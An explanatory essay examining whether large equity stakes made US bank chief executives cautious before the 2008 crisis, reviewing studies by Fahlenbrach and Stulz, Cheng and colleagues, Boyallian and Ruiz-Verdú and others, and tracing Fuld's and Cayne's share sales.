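# Executive equity stakes and risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis

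## The argument that ownership makes executives careful

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the five major US investment banks, collapsed in 2008. Each had a chief executive with a fortune tied to the bank. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) valued the shares and options that the heads of 95 US banks held in their own companies at the end of 2006. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held the most, at $1,062 million, followed by Richard Fuld of Lehman at $911.5 million. Nobody else in the sample held as much as $350 million.

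Many people expect holdings like these to make an executive careful, because someone who will lose a billion dollars if the company fails seems to have a strong reason to prevent that. The ownership argument is that a large equity stake (the shares and share options a person holds in a company) makes an executive avoid risks that could ruin the company. The argument also matters outside banking. Founders and staff of the companies that build the most capable AI systems hold equity in them, and if the argument is sound, that equity is a kind of safeguard.

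Cayne and Fuld look like plain counterexamples to the claim that ownership makes executives careful. But James Kwak, writing on the economics blog The Baseline Scenario, noted that defenders of Wall Street pay cited Fuld's loss to argue that he must have had good long-term incentives, so bad incentives could not explain the disaster. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, in *Paid to Fail*, describe a "standard narrative" in which the collapse wiped out the executives along with their firms, and say that it led commentators to play down pay as a cause. Both sides infer too much from two cases. A careful executive's bank can still fail, and two failures cannot show how large stakes affect executives in general.

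### What executives own

A share is a claim on part of what a company is worth after it has paid its debts. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company owns $8 billion of assets and owes $10 billion, its shares are worth nothing, but its lenders cannot make the shareholders pay the missing $2 billion.

A share option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If an executive holds an option to buy at $50 and the share rises to $80, the option yields $30. If the share falls to $20, the executive does not use the option, which yields zero rather than a loss. Shares and options usually do not fully belong to the executive until they vest, which happens on a set date or when a condition is met, such as five more years in the job.

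An executive's percentage stake and dollar stake can give very different impressions of the same person. The percentage stake is the fraction of the company's shares that the executive owns, with options counted by how closely they follow the share price. The dollar stake is the amount the executive gains or loses when the share price moves by 1%. Someone who owns 1% of a $100 billion bank has a dollar stake of $10 million, while someone who owns half of a $20 million firm has a much larger percentage stake but a dollar stake of only $100,000.

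Leverage is the extent to which a company has paid for its assets with borrowed money. An investor who buys $100 of assets with $10 of savings and $90 of debt makes a 50% return on the savings if the assets rise by 5%. The investor loses half the savings if the assets fall by 5%, and all of them if the assets fall by 10%.

### The crisis in brief

During the American housing boom of the 2000s, lenders made many risky loans to home buyers. Banks packaged the loans into mortgage securities, which are tradable claims on the borrowers' repayments. They sold these securities to investors around the world but also kept a lot of them. When house prices fell, borrowers stopped paying and the securities lost value.

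Leverage made losses on mortgages a threat to the banks' survival. By 2007 the five major investment banks had, by one measure, as much as $40 of assets for every $1 of capital, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. Capital here means the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before lenders do. At 40 to 1, a 2.5% fall in the value of the assets wipes out all of it. The commission found that Lehman had built up holdings of real estate and related securities worth more than four times its total equity, almost double the amount of two years earlier. If those holdings lost a quarter of their value, Lehman's shareholders would have nothing left.

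The banks had also borrowed much of the money overnight, so they needed lenders to renew the loans every day. On Thursday, March 13, 2008, Bear Stearns told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it expected many of those lenders to refuse to renew the next morning. It would then have had to file for bankruptcy. The New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* records that the New York Fed lent it $12.9 billion before the market opened on Friday, which kept it out of bankruptcy until the weekend. According to Business Insider, JPMorgan Chase agreed that Sunday to buy Bear Stearns, which had about $400 billion of assets, for $2 a share, and later raised the price to $10. The Federal Reserve helped finance the deal.

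Lehman found no such buyer, despite a desperate search. The US authorities let it fail over the weekend of September 14, and it filed for bankruptcy on the Monday. An account of that weekend carried by VPM (2009), a public broadcaster, calls the bankruptcy the largest in American history. The New York Fed stepped in to support the insurer AIG a day after the filing. Credit markets seized up and the economy fell into a deep recession.

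### Where the argument comes from

Adam Smith gave the classic statement of the idea that owners take better care than hired managers in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Directors of joint-stock companies, he wrote, are "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", and nobody should expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in a private firm. He thought the number of owners mattered as well. He was not surprised that the South Sea Company, with immense capital divided among an immense number of shareholders, was mismanaged. The Hudson's Bay Company had moderate capital and few owners, which made it close to a partnership, and he thought it might be run with nearly the same care.

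Smith also observed that limited liability drew people into joint-stock companies who would never have risked their fortunes in a partnership. A partner was liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune, whereas a shareholder could lose only his share. Smith's account therefore suggests that limited liability encourages risk-taking, even though ownership encourages vigilance.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with Smith's passage and build a model from it. A manager who owns the entire company and spends a dollar of its money on a grander office loses a dollar of personal wealth, so the manager stops spending when the office is no longer worth it. If the manager sells some shares to outsiders and keeps a fraction α, the same dollar of luxury costs the manager only α dollars, or 95 cents at 95% ownership and 10 cents at 10%. The manager therefore spends more on luxuries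 as the stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling thought that a loss of effort was probably the bigger problem, because a smaller stake also reduces the manager's reward for the tiring work of finding profitable new ventures.

In their model, the original owner bears the loss in value from selling part of the company, because buyers expect it and offer less for the shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under a sole owner's care and $96 million under a half-owner's. Outsiders will pay $48 million for half the shares, not $50 million. The founder ends up with $48 million in cash and $48 million in shares, and so bears the entire $4 million loss. Founders therefore have their own reason to accept audits and other limits on what they can do.

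This is a strong result, but it concerns waste and idleness, and it depends on the manager's percentage stake. It does not imply that owners will avoid risky projects. If anything, a manager with a larger percentage stake should look for more new ventures. Jensen and Meckling's conclusion about companies with large debts is close to the reverse of the ownership argument. They argue that an owner-manager who has put in $10,000 and borrowed $100 million has a strong incentive to gamble, since the lenders would bear most of a loss.

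The part of the theory that reached boardrooms concerned the percentage of the company that executives owned. *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for each $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, through all channels, including salary, options, shares and the chance of dismissal. On that estimate, a chief executive who destroys $10 million of shareholder value loses $32,500. Most chief executives held trivial fractions of their company's stock, and those fractions had shrunk over fifty years.

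Looking back on this work, Kevin Murphy says the figure was hardly enough to steer executives toward good projects and away from bad ones. He and Jensen urged companies to pay more in shares and options. The use of options then grew rapidly in the 1990s, although Murphy attributes this mostly to laws that Congress had passed to restrain pay. Companies added the options to existing salaries and bonuses, whereas he and Jensen had naively expected them to replace other pay.

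Both men later revised some of their assumptions. Their case for equity pay had assumed that share prices reflect the long-run effects of executives' current decisions. After the accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies in the early 2000s, they saw that prices could be far too high and that executives might know it. An executive whose wealth consists of overpriced shares has little incentive to correct the price. Murphy adds that most of the companies in those scandals had relied extraordinarily heavily on options, though he does not claim that this caused the scandals.

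Taleb and Sandis (2013), *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, is the clearest source for the version of the ownership argument that is mainly about catastrophe. A tail event is a rare and extreme outcome, such as a crash that comes once in decades and outweighs all the ordinary years between. Past data give little warning of such events, so a manager can collect bonuses for years on a strategy that will eventually fail disastrously, and can hide the danger from anyone who judges by results. Taleb and Sandis propose a rule in place of better measurement: people whose actions could harm others should have to bear some of the damage themselves. Their model is the Babylonian code of Hammurabi. A builder knows where he has cut corners and can hide this best in the foundation, but under the code he was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner.

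Taleb and Sandis expect the rule to work in two ways. It deters people who know that they are imposing a risk, and it removes those who do not know, as road accidents eventually remove bad drivers. The second effect comes only after the damage is done, which is little help when the first failure is as large as that of Lehman Brothers. Taleb and Sandis describe the rule as necessary and "perhaps not sufficient", and they concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies may take more risk as a result. Hammurabi's penalty for the builder was also death, which is much harsher than the loss of shares that a bank chief with limited liability faces.

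### Aligned with whom?

People who favour equity pay often say that it "aligns incentives". The phrase is incomplete because an executive's interests may align with those of shareholders, lenders or the public, and in a heavily indebted bank those groups' interests differ.

If the investment bank with $40 of assets and $1 of capital loses a tenth of the value of its assets, it loses $4. The shareholders lose only their $1, and the other $3 falls on the lenders, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. An executive who shares fully in the shareholders' fortunes is therefore exposed to only a quarter of the bank's loss. The damage also extends to families, most of whom had no claim on any investment bank. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted about four million families who had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million who were in the process or seriously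 behind on payments.

Unlike the public, lenders have a contract with the borrower and can use it to protect themselves up to a point. Jensen and Meckling explain that lenders can charge more interest when they expect gambling, or write limits on the borrower's conduct into the loan. Full protection would require contracts so detailed that the lenders would practically be running the company.

The best economic case for the ownership argument depends on executives being more cautious than other shareholders want, not just aligned with them. Most shareholders in a big bank spread their money over many companies and can afford to see one fail, but the chief executive often cannot. Fahlenbrach and Stulz therefore say that large holdings could lead chief executives to avoid some risks that would be profitable for shareholders, and to borrow less than shareholders would like. Diversified shareholders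 would see this caution as a defect, and one way to correct it is to give executives options, which gain from big price swings. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also point to pre-crisis research suggesting that tying bank pay more closely to shareholder returns could make the financial system riskier.

So a pay package can align an executive's interests perfectly with those of shareholders and still make the bank more dangerous to everyone else. Whether it does is an empirical question, and separating the ownership argument's assumptions makes the argument easier to test.

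### Five premises

The argument is that an executive who owns a lot of shares will avoid risks that could ruin the company, which makes the rest of us safer. It depends on roughly the following assumptions.

1. Ruin of the company would cost the executive a great deal. What counts is the loss set against everything else the executive has. A $50 million stake is a life's fortune to someone with $1 million in other assets and a bad year to someone with $500 million elsewhere. Evidence against this premise would be executives who lost their whole stake and remained about as rich as before.

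2. The executive will still hold the stake when the loss comes. Shares deter only while someone owns them. Cashing out means turning shares, options or bonuses into money that a later collapse cannot take back, and it need not involve any foresight or bad faith. Kwak, on The Baseline Scenario, imagines Satan offering a bank chief a deal: follow a risky strategy, collect a bonus each year, sell some shares each year at a rising price, receive new ones, and one day lose whatever is left. Kwak thinks anyone would accept, because the money taken out along the way exceeds what caution would have earned. Records of large sales and cash bonuses in the years before a collapse would count against the premise, even if the executive also lost a fortune on the last day.

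3. The possible loss outweighs what the risk could add to the stake. Shares rise as well as fall, so a bigger stake also means a bigger prize. Suppose a strategy has nine chances in ten of adding $30 million to a $100 million stake and one chance in ten of wiping it out. On average it gains $17 million. To turn it down, the executive must mind losing the $100 million more than nine times as much as he or she would enjoy the extra $30 million. That is believable of someone with no other wealth, and less so of someone who has been selling shares for a decade. The premise would be in trouble if banks whose chiefs had larger stakes turned out to take more risk than similar banks, or if dangerous strategies regularly raised the value of the stake in expectation.

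4. The executive sees the risk. Hammurabi's builder knew what was in the foundation. The head of a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets may not, and the tail events that worry Taleb and Sandis are precisely the ones that past results do not reveal. A stake gives its owner a motive to look for danger but no guarantee of finding it. Executives who bought shares in their own bank, or kept shares they were free to sell, while its position was getting worse would be evidence that they had missed what was coming.

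5. What would harm others would also harm the stake. Without this premise the other four protect only the company. It fails when losses run past the point where the shares are worth nothing, as in the $40 bank. It also fails when a company does harm that never reaches its share price, because the victims cannot sue, say, or because the damage appears long after the profits. Any case in which outsiders suffered badly while the shares held up or rose would count against it.

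The same fact can support one premise of the ownership argument and weaken another. An executive who never sold a share and lost everything is good evidence that executives keep their stakes until the loss. But that executive either failed to see the danger or saw it and thought the gamble worthwhile, and in both cases the stake did not make the executive careful enough to avoid the loss. Heavy selling before a collapse is just as ambiguous, since the seller may have had private knowledge of the danger or may only have wanted to diversify.

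## How banks with heavily invested chief executives fared

Cayne and Fuld were only two of the many bank chiefs who owned a lot of their own bank's stock in 2006. If large stakes make executives careful, these chiefs' banks should have done better than others in 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared the banks and found no sign of this. Banks whose chiefs had larger dollar stakes did somewhat worse.

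### Ninety-five banks in one crisis

The sample began with 98 banks in a commercial database of executive pay. Three had just changed chief executive and did not report the chief's holdings, which left 95. These range from Citigroup to regional banks and include the five major investment banks. The median bank had $15.5 billion of assets, and together the banks had $12.3 trillion. By December 2008, only 77 of the 95 were still trading on a major exchange.

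Chief executives held an average of $87.5 million in their own bank's shares and options at the end of 2006. The median was $35.6 million because a few held far more than the rest. Twenty-one held more than $100 million. Stan O'Neal of Merrill Lynch, with $349 million, and Angelo Mozilo of the mortgage lender Countrywide, with $320.9 million, had the largest holdings after Cayne and Fuld.

The median bank chief executive's holdings were worth about eight times a year's total pay, so in a bad year for the share price, the executive could easily lose as much on them as they earned. Many companies require a chief executive to hold shares worth three to five times base salary. The median bank chief executive held more than 25 times base salary, so most of the holding was voluntary.

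Bank chiefs' percentage stakes were also high for large companies. The median chief gained about $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained, compared with $4.36 at large American companies in 1996. Jensen and Murphy had complained in 1990 that chief executives' wealth depended too little on their companies' share prices. By that standard, bank chiefs had unusually good incentives just before the crisis.

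Fahlenbrach and Stulz then used regressions to compare banks with similar market values, 2006 share returns and ratios of accounting value to market value. The regressions estimate how outcomes, mainly the return on a bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, varied with the dollar value of the chief executive's stake at the end of 2006.

It also accounts for the chief executive's cash bonus and for vega, the amount by which the executive's options gain value when the share price becomes more volatile. Finance researchers often use vega to measure how strongly options reward risk.

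A dollar stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured stakes on a logarithmic scale, so a stake one standard deviation larger is about 4.7 times as large. Suppose a bank lost 40% of its share value, and its chief executive had gained or lost $500,000 with each 1% move in the share price. An otherwise similar bank whose chief executive gained or lost $2.3 million with each 1% move would, on average, have lost almost 50%.

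Return on equity, which is profit as a fraction of the shareholders' money on the bank's books, was also lower, by 10.5 percentage points, for the same difference in dollar stake.

Neither of two commonly blamed features of executive pay was reliably linked to worse bank performance. Banks whose chiefs had a high vega did no worse than others. Banks that paid large cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns in a simple comparison, but the difference vanished after Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for the bank's size and its ratio of accounting value to market value.

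When Fahlenbrach and Stulz dropped all the investment banks, including those run by Cayne and Fuld, the estimated effect of the dollar stake on returns grew by about a quarter, so those two chief executives do not explain the result. In the same regression, banks with one percentage point more Tier 1 capital, the regulators' main measure of a bank's cushion against losses, had returns almost four percentage points higher.

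However, the main estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the data are roughly compatible with both an effect close to zero and one twice as large as estimated. All the characteristics together account for only a fifth of the variation in returns across banks.

### What the chiefs lost

Bank chief executives generally did not sell their shares in time to avoid losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed the shareholdings of 80 of them through the crisis and found an average loss of $31.5 million, about half of what the shares had been worth. The median loss was $5.1 million. A quarter of the executives lost less than $1 million, and at least one made money.

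These figures cover only shares, but the chief executives' options also did badly. The proportion of older options with an exercise price above the market price rose from 12% at the end of 2006 to about 70% at the end of 2008. The figures also exclude later losses on shares that chief executives kept after leaving the job.

More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales, apart from shares they bought with options and sold immediately. In most quarters of 2007 and 2008, the group sold around 2% of its holdings, and new grants roughly offset these sales. Sales jumped in the quarter when Lehman failed. Executives who traded in that quarter sold almost 10% of their holdings on average, but much of the damage had already happened.

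An executive can also avoid losses while keeping the shares. In a collar, for example, the owner gives up some of the gain from a price rise in exchange for protection against a fall. American executives have had to report such deals since 1996. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched the filings for collars and similar contracts and found none. Some chief executives may have hidden such contracts, but doing so would probably have been illegal.

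This is good evidence for one premise of the ownership argument, at least over these two years. The executives still held their stakes when the losses came. The figures start at the end of 2006, so they leave out what executives made from selling shares in earlier years. They also leave out each executive's other wealth, so someone who lost $31 million may still have been very rich.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that a lack of alignment between the interests of chief executives and shareholders cannot explain the crisis. They think it plausible that chief executives with large stakes took risks that looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly. If so, the stakes worked as shareholders intended but did not protect the banks.

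### Dollars and percentages

The result seems to depend on how one measures the stake. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of the company an executive owned instead of the dollar value, the link with share returns was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This may mean that executives respond to the dollars they have at risk and not to the fraction of the company they own.

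But among banks of the same size, the dollar amount a chief executive gains when the shares rise by 1% is almost proportional to the percentage of the bank he or she owns. A chief who owns 1% of a $10 billion bank gains $1 million from such a rise, and one who owns 2% gains $2 million. Since both regressions hold market value fixed, switching from dollars to percentages should have changed the estimate very little. Instead it shrank from −0.062 to −0.036, while the standard error stayed at 0.030.

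The likely explanation is that Fahlenbrach and Stulz changed two things at once. Along with the dollar stake, they replaced dollar vega with percentage vega, the gain from volatility divided by the value of the whole holding. This changes which executives the regression compares.

The dollar version compares chief executives whose options gain the same number of dollars from volatility, so one with a larger stake must have more shares, or options that behave like shares. The percentage version compares chief executives whose holdings have the same mix, so one with a larger stake has more of everything, including the options that gain from volatility.

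A little algebra shows how far this goes. Write D for the dollar stake and V for dollar vega. The percentage version of vega is roughly V divided by D, apart from a constant. On a logarithmic scale, division becomes subtraction, so

a·log D + b·log V = (a + b)·log D + b·log(V/D).

The stake's coefficient in the percentage version should therefore be close to a + b, the sum of the stake and vega coefficients in the dollar version. For share returns, that sum is −0.062 + 0.025 = −0.037, and the published figure is −0.036. Without the investment banks, it is −0.079 + 0.030 = −0.049, and for return on equity it is −0.068 + 0.025 = −0.043. Both match the published figures exactly. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also trimmed extreme values from the dollar measures only, but the close match suggests that this made little difference.

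The tables show that, with option risk held constant, larger shareholdings went with worse returns. The evidence is weaker for increasing shares and options together in the same mix. The tables do not show that the dollar value of a stake matters and the percentage owned does not. The estimate for the stake is negative in all twelve published regressions that include a full set of controls, whereas the ownership argument predicts better results at banks whose chiefs had larger stakes. The twelve regressions are not independent tests, because they use largely the same banks in the same crisis.

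### Did the stakes cause the losses?

The ownership argument is about the risks executives choose, but share returns measure how those risks turned out. The 2008 crisis hurt banks that had bet on American housing, while a bank that had lent just as recklessly to oil companies might have come through looking prudent. With only one crisis to study, it is hard to tell whether the banks that did worst had taken more risk than others or had just taken it in housing.

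Risk-taking may also have increased the value of chief executives' stakes. Suppose two banks were each worth $3 billion at the end of 2006, but one had been worth that for years and the other had tripled in value by expanding into risky mortgages. If each had given its chief executive $10 million of shares before the boom, the stake at the steady bank would still be worth $10 million and the stake at the mortgage lender would be worth $30 million. When house prices fell, the bank with the larger stake would do worse, even though the stake had not caused the risky lending. Fahlenbrach and Stulz control for share returns in 2006, but not for the full rise in share prices over the preceding years.

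In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) argue more systematically that a firm's risk comes before its high pay. They first note that Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide and AIG paid their top executives unusually well for companies of their size and type. They think this may be because executives at risky firms demand more pay, whereas many people concluded that high pay had caused reckless behaviour.

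In their model, a company gives its manager a fixed salary and a fraction β of what the company produces. The fraction motivates the manager to work hard, but it also exposes the manager to luck. The company has to offer enough to stop the manager from leaving, so total expected pay is

pay = value of the manager's best alternative + cost of effort + (γ/2)·β²·σ²

where σ is the typical size of the swings in the company's results and γ is how much the manager dislikes risk. The final term is compensation for bearing risk. If a manager owns 1% of a company whose value typically swings by $1 billion, the manager's wealth swings by $10 million. Suppose the manager wants an extra $1 million to put up with that. At a company with swings twice as large and the same 1% stake, the manager wants an extra $4 million, because the term depends on the square of the swing.

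In the simplest version of the theory, a riskier company saves money by giving its manager a smaller ownership stake. Cheng and colleagues argue that financial firms may not do this because a manager's effort is worth more at riskier firms. A trader handling complicated positions, for example, can make or lose far more than a clerk handling safe loans. If the value of effort rises in proportion to the firm's risk (σ), it offsets the savings from a smaller stake, and the best ownership fraction stays the same. Total pay then has to rise with risk, even though no one took risks because of their pay.

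Cheng and colleagues tested this using 2,631 yearly observations of 349 American banks, securities dealers and insurers from 1992 to 2008. They took the average pay of the top five executives and removed the part that the firm's size and line of business could explain. They measured risk by the volatility of the firm's shares and by beta, which is how strongly the shares move with the stock market.

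Pay was clearly higher at riskier firms. Firms whose beta was one standard deviation higher in the previous year had pay 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the figure for volatility was 0.24. The top executives' combined percentage stake had no detectable link with beta and only a weak positive link with volatility. Cheng and colleagues report the same result when the stake is measured in dollars.

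Cheng and colleagues measured the risk of 260 firms in the year after their shares began trading, which for half of the firms was 1987 or earlier. Firms that were riskier then paid their executives more between 1992 and 2008. Pay in 2000 cannot have caused risk in 1987, so at least some of the link between pay and risk must have another explanation. Riskier firms also earned more revenue per dollar of assets, as one would expect if effort were worth more at those firms.

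The timing is suggestive, but it does not rule out that pay affected risk. Pay practices, like risk, persist from year to year, so a firm that already paid aggressively when it listed could have attracted aggressive people from the start. Both explanations can also be true, since a risky bank may have to pay more, and the pay may then encourage it to stay risky.

A larger problem with applying the study to the ownership argument is that its model treats a firm's risk as fixed and outside the manager's control, while the ownership argument is about managers who can change it. Cheng goes further than the model in *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, a Tuck School of Business article for general readers. He suggests that shareholders wanted risk for the sake of higher returns and paid managers to take it. If so, managers do choose risk, and their stakes reward them for doing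 what shareholders want.

Firms with higher insider ownership were not safer on the whole, as they should have been if large stakes made executives much more careful. When Cheng and colleagues measured risk at the time of listing, the riskier firms had significantly larger insider stakes. Stakes could still have reduced risk if the riskiest firms gave executives the largest stakes and these offset only part of the extra risk, but the study provides no evidence of this.

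The correlation between larger chief executive stakes and worse crisis performance at the 95 banks does not by itself show that the stakes led to risk-taking. If risky banks pay more, and pay much of it in stock, their chief executives will build up larger stakes. Those banks will then do worse in a crisis whether or not the stakes affected anyone's decisions.

### Failures and emergency loans

The ownership argument is about ruin, and a bank can lose half its market value and survive, so a fall in the share price is not a direct test of it. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú looked at failure itself in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*. They measured the dollar value of chief executives' stakes in 2006 at 129 large American financial firms. They counted 19 of the firms as failures by 2010, including those that sold themselves in distress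 with the help or under the pressure of the authorities. Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Countrywide therefore count as failures, though none went through bankruptcy.

Some researchers suspected that a chief executive's large equity stake encourages gambling only when the bank is so leveraged that lenders would bear much of the loss.

Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú compared a chief executive at the 75th percentile of dollar stakes in the sample with one at the 25th. In a firm with high leverage, the larger stake was associated with a probability of failure nine percentage points higher, a big difference given that about 15% of the firms failed. In a firm with low leverage, the estimated difference was five points, but they found no reliable link among the less indebted firms.

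The contrast was sharper among ordinary bank holding companies, which own commercial banks. For these companies, the larger stake was associated with a probability of failure 23 percentage points higher when leverage was high, but only about five points higher when it was low. Vega was not reliably linked to failure, which agrees with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's findings.

Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú also checked whether the failed firms had simply been badly run. Before the crisis, these firms had been no less profitable than others, and on one measure they had been more profitable. This suggests risk-taking more than incompetence, because risky strategies tend to be profitable until they fail.

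Nineteen failures is a small sample for estimating how two characteristics interact. The pattern was weaker when Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú used share returns or volatility in place of failure, and weaker again in the calmer years before and after the crisis. They suggest that ordinary measures of risk don't capture a bank's exposure to a rare disaster until it happens. This explanation is reasonable, but it means their strongest evidence comes from a single episode, as does that of Fahlenbrach and Stulz.

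The link between equity stakes and risk could also come from hiring. Risky banks may look for chief executives who are comfortable with risk, and such people may be more willing to hold a lot of stock. Controlling for a chief executive's age and estimated outside wealth did not remove the pattern, though neither is a good measure of appetite for risk. For hiring to explain the role of leverage as well, risky banks would have to seek out bold chief executives when they are deep in debt but not when they have little debt, and it is not obvious why they would.

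The main evidence on the other side comes from *CEO Compensation and Risk-Taking at Financial Firms* (Gande and Kalpathy, 2017), which measured trouble by the emergency loans that the Federal Reserve made to the largest American financial firms during the crisis. Firms whose chief executives had a higher vega before the crisis borrowed more and took longer to repay. Gande and Kalpathy also found some evidence, which they describe as somewhat weaker, that a larger dollar stake reduced these problems.

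Both findings differ from those of Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found no harm from vega and worse results at banks whose chief executives held larger stakes. Part of the reason may be that the studies measured different outcomes. Emergency borrowing shows which firms were short of cash, but a firm that needs a large loan in a panic may not be the one whose shareholders lose the most.

The other part may be that vega and the dollar stake are hard to separate in a regression, because chief executives with many options tend to have a lot of both. The change from −0.062 to −0.036 shows how sensitive the result can be to the way vega enters the calculation. With around a hundred banks, modest differences in the sample or method could change which measure appears harmful. Gande and Kalpathy's finding is therefore a reason to doubt that large stakes were harmful at every kind of bank, but it is not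 strong enough to establish that they were protective.

### Shares, options and decisions before the crisis

One way around the problem is to count shares and options separately. Luo and Song (2012), in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*, did this for 242 listed banks between 1993 and 2011, measuring holdings by dollar value instead of vega. Banks whose chief executives held more options took more risk over the whole period but did not have better returns or profits. During the crisis, these banks performed worse and were more likely to fail. The chief executives' shareholdings made no difference.

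Luo and Song's finding on options contradicts Fahlenbrach and Stulz's, perhaps because the two papers used different measures. At the end of 2006, most of the bank chiefs' options had exercise prices below, or well below, the market price. Options with exercise prices far below the market price behave much like shares and have a low vega, but can still be worth a great deal. Luo and Song's measure could therefore reflect the size of the equity stake as well as the special appeal of options. They traced the effect in the crisis to options the chief could already exercise. Their result on shares matters most for the ownership argument, because plain share ownership is the form of equity that should produce caution, and they found no benefit from it.

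In *Executive Compensation and Business Policy Choices at U.S. Commercial Banks*, DeYoung, Peng and Yan (2010) examined the decisions banks made before the crisis, whereas the crisis studies all infer risk from what went wrong afterwards. Their data cover 134 commercial banks and 200 chief executives from 1994 to 2006. The decisions included how much income a bank earned from fees instead of interest, and how much it invested in mortgage securities not backed by government-sponsored companies like Fannie Mae. Those securities often contained the riskier loans that later did the damage.

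DeYoung and his co-authors also addressed reverse causation more directly. A board may give a chief executive more options because the bank has already chosen a risky strategy, so the researchers estimated the effects in both directions together, using one equation for how pay incentives affect the bank's choices and others for how those choices affect pay incentives. The method works only if each equation includes a factor that influences one side but not the other. They used local economic conditions for the bank's choices, and the chief executive's salary and years in the job for the incentives. One can question those assumptions, since a chief executive who has been in the job for twenty years may well run a different sort of bank.

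One study found that banks whose chief executives had a higher vega, meaning that their wealth rose more when the bank's stock became more volatile, moved further into fee-earning business, bought more of the risky mortgage securities and took more credit risk. The link became stronger after 1999, when Congress allowed commercial banks into more lines of business. In the later years, boards also appeared to reduce risk-taking incentives at the riskiest banks and strengthen them at safer ones.

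DeYoung said in the University of Kansas' *Professor examines risk-taking incentives of bank CEOs prior to financial crisis* (2012) that pay incentives had increased risk-taking at banks of all sizes. He said the boards of the largest banks, whose failure does the most harm to others, had not tried to moderate it.

The study by DeYoung and colleagues is the best evidence that pay incentives changed what bank executives did, because the executives made the risky choices before anyone knew how they would turn out. But it is mainly evidence about vega, the sensitivity of an executive's wealth to the volatility of the bank's stock. DeYoung and colleagues thought the dollar stake's effect was uncertain in theory, but assumed in their tests that it would encourage caution.

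Several studies of companies outside finance found that larger dollar stakes went with less risky policies, so the argument that ownership encourages caution may hold for many ordinary companies. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check on 1,306 manufacturers and found that insiders owned less of the companies with a higher beta, though the difference was tiny. If stakes encourage caution at manufacturers but not at banks, leverage is an obvious possible reason, and it is the one that Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found.

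The studies define both stakes and risk differently, which accounts for some of the disagreement between them:

| Study | Measure of stake | Measure of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | Chief executive's dollar and percentage stakes, end of 2006 | Share returns and return on equity in the crisis | Larger dollar stakes went with worse results; percentage stakes had no significant link with returns |
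| Cheng and colleagues | Top five executives' percentage stake, 1992–2008 | Volatility and beta, in the previous year and at listing | No clear link with the previous year's risk; larger stakes at firms that were risky when they listed |
| Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú | Chief executive's dollar stake, 2006 | Failure or distressed sale, 2007–2010 | Larger stakes went with more failures at highly leveraged firms; no reliable link at others |
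| Gande and Kalpathy | Chief executive's vega and dollar stake before the crisis | Size and length of Federal Reserve emergency loans | Higher vega went with more borrowing; weaker evidence that larger dollar stakes went with less |
| Luo and Song | Value of the chief executive's shares and of the options, 1993–2011 | Bank risk, failure and performance in the crisis | Options went with more risk and failure; shares had no link |
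| DeYoung and colleagues | Mainly the chief executive's vega, 1994–2006 | Business choices before the crisis | Higher vega went with riskier choices |

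## Shares sold before the collapse

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that most bank chief executives kept their shares through 2007 and 2008. But many had run their banks for years by then, collecting bonuses and selling shares along the way. A test of whether executives still hold their stakes when the loss comes therefore has to include those earlier sales.

### Nine years at Bear Stearns and Lehman

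Cayne still held 5.6 million Bear Stearns shares in March 2008. They had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007, and he got $61 million for them. Fuld held 10.8 million Lehman shares at the start of 2008, worth $931 million at their peak and nothing after the bankruptcy. Most commentary on the two men relied on these paper losses, meaning falls in the value of shares the owner has not sold. The New York Times columnist Floyd Norris, for example, wrote that most of Fuld's pay was in stock and options that he never cashed in.

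Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used the trades that executives have to report to the US securities regulator to calculate how much Fuld and Cayne took in from selling shares. Between 2000 and 2008, Fuld took in $461 million from Lehman shares, after subtracting what he paid to buy shares and exercise options. Cayne took in $289 million from Bear Stearns shares.

Bebchuk and his co-authors also totaled what the top five executives at each bank received from shares and cash bonuses. The Bear Stearns team received about $1.11 billion from shares and $327 million in bonuses. Including the $29 million of stock they still held after the rescue, their total was $1.46 billion. The Lehman team received $850 million from shares and $164 million in bonuses, for a total of $1.01 billion. These figures are in 2009 dollars and exclude salaries, which were small by comparison.

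The boards of Bear Stearns and Lehman awarded bonuses for record earnings and rising share prices. Lehman's top executives received bonuses for 2007, partly for "successfully navigating the difficult credit and mortgage market environments", while Bear Stearns's received none. When the banks began losing money, the executives kept all their bonuses from earlier years.

Some of the money from share sales was wealth that the executives already had in 2000, so Bebchuk and colleagues compared it with the value of their holdings at the start of that year. The Bear Stearns team had started with $798 million and the Lehman team with $601 million. By this measure, the Bear Stearns team gained about $664 million and the Lehman team about $413 million. Shareholders who bought in 2000 and held until 2008 lost most of their investment.

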